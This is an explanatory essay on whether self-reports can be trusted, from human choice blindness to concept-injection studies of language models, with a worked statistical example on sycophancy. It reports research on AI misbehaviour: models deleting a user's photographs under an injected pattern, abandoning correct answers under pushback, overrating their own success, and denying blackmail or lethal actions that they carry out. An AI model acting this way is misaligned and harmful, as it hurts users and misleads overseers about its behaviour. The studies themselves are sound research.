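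Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the total to at most 26%. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones, and they noticed slightly more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports the same effect for the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half of the switches.

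After a swap, people gave reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for their real choices. Some reasons were certainly false, as when a participant who had picked a blonde said she had chosen the face for its dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it.

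Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers could show only that a group's reasons were wrong on average. A choice blindness experiment can catch one person giving a reason for a choice she didn't make. Her reasons for real choices may still be true, and she may remember little about a quick choice between strangers' faces. But a listener couldn't have told the invented reasons from the others by how they sounded.

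### Tracing a model's stated reasons to its choices

Researchers can check whether a model's stated reason and its choice have the same source. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to choose products for fictional characters, then kept training it on choices alone. The correlation between its stated weights and the weights behind its choices rose from .25 to .83, although its choices improved only slightly.

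The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. One model in each pair started from the early version, which described its choices badly, and the other from the later version. The researchers measured how much each part of the new training contributed to choosing and to stating reasons. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and in the accurate models both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, stating reasons still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. Across all parts, the overlap between the two tasks averaged .34 in the accurate models and .08 in the others, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

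This suggests that someone could one day identify unreliable explanations without checking their content. So far it works in a narrow setting, where the researchers had given the model the preferences of invented characters. Model size also mattered. When Atkinson and colleagues trained smaller models from the same family in the same way, the models learned to choose well but not to describe their choices.

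No one has tested the chatbot's remark about dictionaries in this way. "Lookups are faster" is the textbook reason for using a dictionary, so a model could produce that sentence whatever led it to write the code.

### Errors about current experience

People may know their present feelings better than the causes of their choices. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) argues that they make gross errors even about those feelings, including when they reflect at length. Schwitzgebel asks, for example, whether joy is entirely a matter of bodily feelings, how much of the visual field is clear at any moment, and whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond images and emotions.

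If introspection were reliable, people should be able to answer questions about their own experience correctly and in detail, but they usually can't. Philosophers also disagree about whether thoughts have a distinctive feel, and some on each side are equally sure they are right. It is more likely that one side is wrong about its own mind than that their experiences differ. Schwitzgebel accepts that some judgements, such as "I am thinking", can't be wrong, but he considers them trivial because making the judgement is what makes it true.

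According to a review of his later book, *Perplexities of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schwitzgebel thinks that a full science of the mind needs introspection but that introspection is unreliable in everyday circumstances as well as artificial ones.

One reply, *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are prone to error about the most general features of their experience, and asks what follows philosophically. Perhaps not much follows for someone judging a single report. The student who says she was nervous isn't claiming to know whether nervousness is entirely bodily. Vazire found that people's ratings of their own anxiety predicted their nervous behaviour better than their friends' ratings did, so such reports carry some information, although the ratings covered how anxious people usually are rather than how they felt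 at one moment. A reader can reasonably believe the student when she says she was nervous, and be more doubtful if she then describes exactly what the feeling was like.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Researchers can use a method called concept injection to put something close to a particular thought into a model and check whether the model reports it, which nobody can do with the student. Lindsey asked Claude models to "Tell me about" each of 50 words, such as "bread", and recorded the activity inside the network just before each answer. He then subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. Next, he told a model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity at one layer, and asked whether it noticed anything. The prompt was the same whether or not he had injected a pattern.

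Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the state correctly | The model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report | The model repeats a description of its design that it learned in training |
| Internality | The state affects the report inside the network, and not through text the model has already written | The model writes several sentences about bread, reads them and concludes that it is preoccupied with bread |
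| Metacognitive representation | The network registers a fact about its state before reporting it | The injected pattern makes "love" the likeliest next word, so the model says "I am thinking about love" |

The fourth is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. Injecting a pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes, I notice an injected thought" more likely. He therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Claude Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

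Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Weaker injections often had no visible effect. Stronger ones could dominate the answer, as when a model injected with the "dust" pattern said it saw a speck of dust. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

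A yes from such a model is much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model reports an injection in 20% of those trials and in none of the others. A yes then means that a concept was injected, but a no lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

A yes is also weaker evidence of an injection when the question doesn't mention injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and in 42% of trials with one. At those rates, a yes raises the probability of an injection from 50% to 68%. Only two of the 50 answers under injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

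Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier reply and asked whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. It had apparently used its earlier activity, and not only the text, to judge whether the word was its own. A stray "bread" is much more surprising than a second attractive face, so the result doesn't mean the model is less prone to choice blindness than people are.

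### Noticing that something is odd without knowing what

Noticing that a concept was injected and identifying that concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B noticed an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly sensed the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

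Qwen's correct guesses also came later, sometimes more than 40 words into the reply, compared with about 12 for wrong ones. Stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer hardly changed how often it detected the injection. When the injection was at later layers, though, stopping it early made Qwen mention the concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, and name the right concept only because continued injection makes them likely to talk about it. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice an effect in themselves and then make up its content.

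Their controls also show that the detection is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to answer yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. Still, at the layers the researchers trusted, its yes rate was higher for its own injected thoughts than for any of these control questions, so some real detection seems to remain.

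### Confusing an odd prompt with an odd state

Singh and colleagues doubt that even this detection is about the model's inner activity. In Lindsey's trials, "someone has changed my activity" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection. In these, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

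Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's result, but both also labelled many of these prompts as injected thoughts. The mistake may be understandable, since the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third option, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that the models can't monitor themselves. A person can know that she is on edge without knowing whether the cause is coffee or an exam. But if a chatbot reports a strange pull towards some topic, the prompt may be the cause.

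Other evidence for self-monitoring has weakened when researchers controlled for clues in the text. In some experiments, models had learned to predict labels calculated from their own inner activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers predicted these labels just as well from the input words alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* asked four open models to raise a score calculated from their inner activity while they repeated one fixed sentence, so they couldn't raise it by changing their wording. Any control they had was small and appeared only in some settings.

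Another objection is that an injection may cause a correct report even if the report does not depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They argue that detecting an injection is the strongest existing test against it, because a pattern for bread is not directly connected to the idea of having been injected.

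Singh and colleagues' requirement that a model represent its state as its own is harder to meet. A model uses its inner activity to judge whether a film review is positive, but this isn't considered introspection. Reporting an injection might be the same kind of judgement, however often the model is right. To rule this out, researchers would have to find a separate monitoring process inside the network.

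### What happens inside the network

Two studies have looked for such a process. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found components that push it towards answering "No" by default. An injected concept triggers many weak signals in earlier layers, which together suppress those components. When the researchers blocked this suppression, the model detected fewer injections.

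The ability to detect injections appeared during post-training, but training models to refuse requests seems to have hidden part of it. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they only trained it to imitate good ones. Removing the pattern of activity behind refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

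A signal may still be present inside a model that denies noticing it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a Qwen model whose answers denied noticing anything. When the prompt included accurate information about how models might introspect, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter task. The prompt listed ten words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". Only its first word counted, so it couldn't use its own reply as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

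| Model | Right position, when there was an injection | "None", when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. A group of 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router" heads influenced which position it named. The researchers then set the gate heads to the activity they had shown when the injection was at one word, and the router heads to the activity they had shown when it was at another. The models named the word used for the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the word used for the gate heads in 3% to 5%.

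This is good evidence of a causal link from the inner change to the report. Zou and colleagues also argue that the models respond to what was injected and not just to any disturbance, because random patterns of the same size produced no more reports than no injection. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because they had picked the 300 concepts that each model located best from a much larger vocabulary and hadn't selected the random patterns. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns in nine of 100 trials when he made them strong enough.

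The study doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' main objection either. When Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with the concept word and injected nothing, the models rarely picked out that word, so they weren't simply reading the concept in the text. But swapping one word in a list of unrelated words is much less odd than telling a model in the prompt that it is obsessed.

### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

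A model that passed all these tests would have shown only that it can detect a planted state when asked to look for one. Its reports of feelings, motives or habits could still be wrong. A report of a motive is a claim about what caused an action, and a report of a habit describes a pattern across many conversations.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) comes closest to testing reports of a feeling. Earlier researchers had found a pattern in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara injected this pattern into three models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Because the injection could alter what a model wrote, the model might infer the change from its own text. Each model therefore also answered the question after seeing the same text without the injection.

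The models almost never reported pain. Llama 3.1 8B did best, naming pain in four of 120 trials at the highest dose, compared with three of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5 32B named it in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the pattern active during the question made little difference at about the dose used in the earlier research.

The pattern was still there to report, since a simple classifier applied to the models' activity could tell injected pain from injected sadness at least 98% of the time. The pattern also affected what the models did. When Qwen2.5 32B was offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% with the sadness pattern.

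Nobody knows whether this pattern involves any feeling, and "pain" may be a poor name for it. When Ferrara asked models with the pattern to complete "I feel:", they often wrote words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but never a word for physical pain. But a poor name can't explain the whole failure, because the models also rarely reported any change. Ferrara tested smaller models than Lindsey did, so larger ones might do better.

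A little training let the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models report the pattern on every new task, but the skill hardly extended to states outside the training. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that read images, points out that trained reports may also rely on signals that merely accompany the state. Without such training, these models would not have warned a user about the photographs, even when asked whether anything was wrong.

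### Whether to believe reports of experience

If a model correctly reports states planted in it, its other reports about itself might deserve more trust than those of a model that can't. Lederman and Mahowald mention another reason to take the evidence seriously. Under the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, a state may be conscious if the system has the right kind of awareness of being in it, so introspective access could be relevant to whether a model has experiences at all. Lederman and Mahowald don't take a position on whether their results show the right kind of access.

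A model that can detect a planted pattern for bread may still be unreliable when it reports finding a problem interesting, which is a very different kind of state. Even when models detected a planted state, they often described it wrongly. Lindsey makes no claim about subjective experience, and he warns that Opus 4.1 may have invented the detail when it called an injected thought "overly intense". The experiments so far justify slightly more confidence that *some* reports depend on inner states, but hardly any more confidence in what a chatbot says its experience is like.

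Zakharova objects that introspection requires a lasting subject, which models lack. The student who remembers being nervous is the same person who took the quiz, but a chatbot's network may serve thousands of conversations at once and usually keeps nothing from one to the next. One possible reply is that there is some continuity within a conversation, since Opus 4.1 used its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say "bread". Whether that is enough for a subject is a philosophical question that can't be settled by measuring detection rates. The question matters a great deal to someone asking whether a model can suffer, but less to someone checking only whether an intruder has altered it.

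Choice blindness shows that a person's fluent, confident reason for a choice is weak evidence of its real cause, and the same is true of a model's. But one of the main reasons to believe people about their feelings doesn't apply to models. The student's friend has the same kind of body and brain as she does. He has felt his own heart race before an exam, and he learned the word "nervous" from people who used it when he was in that state. This gives him some reason to believe her when she says she is nervous, even if Schwitzgebel is right that people misjudge the details of their experience. A chatbot learned "interesting" from text and has no body or brain like his, so only evidence about the chatbot itself could give him a similar reason to believe it. None of these experiments planted interest in a model and checked whether the model reported it.

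## A worked example of weighing one self-report

A claim about typical behaviour is the easiest kind to check from start to finish. In this invented example, a user asks a model how often it would abandon a correct answer if someone pushed back, and the model's answer is 5%. The user then collects three more figures, starting with the one that takes the least effort to get.

| Source | Share of correct answers abandoned (invented) |
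|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 5% |
| The model, about AI assistants in general | 20% |
| Published tests of similar models | 25% |
| Twenty trials of this model | 30% (6 of 20) |

### Naming the claim and its criterion

The criterion is recorded behaviour, namely the share of initially correct answers that the model drops after pushback. *SPINE* (2026), a test of models under sustained pressure, likewise counts a collapse only if the model first stated the correct position.

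The user also has to decide what "pushback" means. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) challenged eleven leading models' answers to moral questions. GPT-5-mini's verdicts shifted by 38 percentage points when the challenge stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when it mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted more under the mild question (22 points, against 13 for the opposite opinion). Across ten of the models, rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost uncorrelated (−.01). The claim of 5% is therefore too vague to test until the user picks a wording. Here the user picks "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) used on four small open models.

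### Two figures that need no testing

In a new conversation, the user asks in how many of 100 such exchanges a capable AI assistant would abandon a correct answer. The model's answer is 20, which is 15 points higher than its estimate for itself. Models' estimates of unflattering behaviour are usually lower for themselves than for others, so the gap isn't evidence that this model abandons correct answers less often. Without measurements, 20% would be the better guess for this model too.

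Measured rates of similar models are better still. In Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test, other models' measured rates correlated .67 with a model's own rates across exam subjects, while its self-reports correlated .03. But those correlations concern which subjects are worse, and the overall rate can differ a good deal between models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports rates of 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6% for three small models under pushback that gave no reasons. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 13% to 27.5% of their judgements from right to wrong when users asserted something false.

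The rate also depends on the questions. One of Lee's models abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers on a broad exam and 3.6% on a set of science questions. The user should therefore look for results from a similar model facing the same kind of pushback on the same kind of question. Suppose the closest match abandoned 25% of its correct answers.

### Twenty trials

The user asks the model questions until it has answered 20 correctly, challenges each correct answer in a separate conversation, and records the final answer. The questions should resemble the ones the user needs answered. Huang and Zhang found that pushback moved models about 40 points more on questions where their own answers were split than on questions they always answered the same way.

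Lee also found that OLMo 2 7B never changed its answer when it had to respond to the challenge immediately, but dropped 19.7% of its correct answers when it could write a full reply first.

Suppose the model gives way in six of the 20 trials. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 20, it runs from about 15% to 52%. That is compatible with the 20% and the 25%, but not with the model's claim. A model that really gave way 5% of the time would do so six or more times in 20 only about once in 3,000 attempts.

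The simpler textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), works badly with so few trials. If the model had never given way, the formula would estimate the true rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson for yes-or-no results. For no failures in 20 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%, so even that result would not have confirmed the claim of 5%.

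The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, so the user needs 20 different questions rather than one question asked 20 times. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing games, many trials shared a prompt. Intervals that accounted for the shared prompts were typically about four times as wide.

### Which number to act on

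The user should act on roughly 30%, because it comes from this model and these questions. The average for similar models, 25%, can refine that estimate slightly. If those models' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average counts as about 18 extra trials (0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.10² − 1). Adding these to the 20 real trials gives (18 × 0.25 + 6) ÷ 38, or about 28%. Hardly any decision would depend on the difference between 28% and 30%.

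Whether 20 trials are enough depends on what the user wants to decide. Suppose the user is considering asking "Are you sure?" after every answer, since a challenge can also lead a model to correct a mistake. Lee gives the effect as:

change in accuracy = share wrong at first × correction rate − share right at first × abandonment rate

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and corrects 40% of its wrong answers when challenged, which is within the range Lee found with full replies. If it abandoned only 5% of its right answers, as it claims, routine challenges would raise accuracy by 4 points (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.05). If it abandoned 30%, they would lower accuracy by 16 points. Challenges lower accuracy whenever this rate is above 10%. Since the whole interval from 15% to 52% is above that, the user can drop the idea of routine challenges without running another trial.

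Choosing between this model and a rival that gives way 20% of the time would take more trials. If the model kept failing at the same rate, 80 more trials would narrow the interval to 22–40%, just enough to favour the rival. Another 300 would narrow it to 26–35%. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials, so for most purposes only the first 80 are worth running.

### How much a self-rating should move a reader

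Sometimes nobody can run trials, and the reader has only the self-rating and some knowledge of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) give a rule for this in *Intuitive Prediction*. Suppose an editor thinks a novel will sell 12,000 copies, while novels of that type sell 4,000 on average. If the editor's guesses correlate about .6 with sales, the best estimate is only 60% of the way from the average to the editor's guess, which is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

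The same rule applies to self-ratings. With both quantities in standard deviations from their averages:

expected behaviour = r × self-rating

A rating two standard deviations above average therefore shifts the expected behaviour by 2r. The table uses three correlations from earlier sections.

| What the correlation describes | r | Shift, in standard deviations | Variance left unexplained (1 − r²) |
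|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' self-described traits, on average | .09 | 0.18 | 99% |
| People's ratings of their own abilities | .29 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Chatbots' self-described verbosity | .40 | 0.80 | 84% |

Even at .40, the highest of these correlations, the range of likely behaviour is 92% as wide as it would be without the self-rating (√(1 − .40²)). Kahneman and Tversky report that many of their students found this hard to accept.

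To apply the formula to the claim of 5%, the user needs self-reports from similar models. Suppose these average 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points, which puts this model's claim two standard deviations below average. Suppose also that the models' measured rates average 25% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected rate for this model then falls from 25% to about 23% if r = .09, or to 17% if r = .40, and both are well above the claimed 5%.

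The formula assumes that behaviour rises linearly with self-ratings and that the model resembles the models used to calculate the correlation. The 92% figure for the range also assumes normal distributions. A bias that all the models share doesn't distort the result, because the formula compares a model's claim with other models' claims rather than with the truth. But if every model gives the same answer, the claims have no spread and the formula can't be used.

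The correlation itself may also be wrong. The interval around Contreras's figure for verbosity is wide, so the shift could be anywhere from 0.36 standard deviations in the wrong direction to 1.40 in the right one.

### The same steps for a claim of ability

Suppose a model says it would complete 80% of a company's programming tasks. The criterion is whether the finished programs pass their tests. The generic-subject question works as before, except that a flattering answer is now too high. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared similar models' predicted and actual success on two sets of command-line tasks. Three models overestimated themselves by 13 to 41 points, and by slightly more on the harder set. Gaps of that size would put the true figure between 39% and 67%. If the company then tries 20 of its own tasks and the model completes 11, the interval is 34% to 74%, which excludes 80%.

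The company can learn more by asking the model about each task separately, since an overconfident model may still give higher estimates for the tasks it is more likely to complete. Asking before the work begins is probably best. In Barkan and colleagues' study, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, predictions made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant.

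### Where the steps stop for a claim of distress

Now suppose the model says that a task is distressing it. The user can classify this as a report of an inner state and ask whether AI assistants in general would find the task distressing. The next step, consulting published tests, fails because they can show how often similar models *say* they are distressed but not how often they are. Running twenty trials with this model has the same problem. Without a criterion, meaning an independent measure of distress, the user has no correlation to put in the formula.

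The user can still test whether the report depends on anything besides wording. Šekrst treats a machine's statement as evidence about itself only if the statement is about the machine that produces it and is connected to the state it reports. If the distress disappears when the user describes the same task in neutral words, that connection is in doubt. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that wording alone could shift the self-reports of models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A report that survives rewording meets only a minimum test, since a model can learn to complain about a kind of task however the user describes it.

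The user could also offer the model a choice between continuing and switching to an equally long task, and count how often it switches. This would measure avoidance, which has a criterion, and leave open whether the model feels anything. Avoidance matters either way, because a model that tends to avoid a task may do it badly. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that welfare-like states, if models have them, will affect behaviour whatever anyone concludes about moral status.

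Evidence from inside the network has a similar limit. Ferrara describes earlier research in which fine-tuned models could press a button that deleted a user's photographs or a model's weights. They pressed it in 50% to 94% of trials when researchers added the "pain" pattern to their activity, and in at most 5% without it. A fear pattern of the same strength didn't have this effect. The pain pattern clearly influenced behaviour, but that doesn't establish that the models felt pain. The strength of the pattern may also depend partly on the character a model is playing. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), which covered 25 models, harms specific to AI scored slightly lower on such a pattern, relative to other harms, when the models played a human or an object.

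The user should first look for an ordinary fault in the task, such as contradictory instructions or a tool that never works. If stopping or changing the task would cause little disruption, doing so is a reasonable precaution even if the user doesn't believe the report.

### Common misreadings

| Misreading | Sign |
|---|---|
| Taking consistency for accuracy | The only evidence is that the answers agree with each other |
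| Taking a flattering average for no information | Someone reports how far the ratings are too high, but not whether higher ratings go with better results |
| Taking a quartile chart for a deficit in self-knowledge | The chart sorts people or models by score, and nobody has tested how well each group can judge itself |
| Taking a denial for evidence of absence | The model gives the same denial about behaviour it is known to show |

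If the model in the example gives the answer 5% in 20 new conversations, the user learns only that its answer is consistent. The answer could still be wrong about the model's behaviour, as the six failures showed.

In the first section's quiz example, all five people guessed two points too high, but their guesses still ranked them correctly. Someone who dismisses a model's inflated predictions as boasting may likewise lose a good guide to which tasks need checking.

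*Unskilled and optimistic* shows why a quartile chart can mislead. Competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session. Their predictions showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern, even though they knew how skilled they were compared with the others and remembered their past results without bias. The weaker players were too hopeful about the next session, but from a chart alone they would have seemed unaware of their own skill level.

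A model can deny a behaviour even when it has all the relevant facts. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the complete text of scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. The models almost always predicted a 0% chance that they would do these things, but measured rates in the lethal scenario reached 85%. A denial is informative only if the model would have admitted the behaviour had it been present. The user can test this by asking in a new conversation about something the model has already done, such as abandoning six correct answers out of 20.
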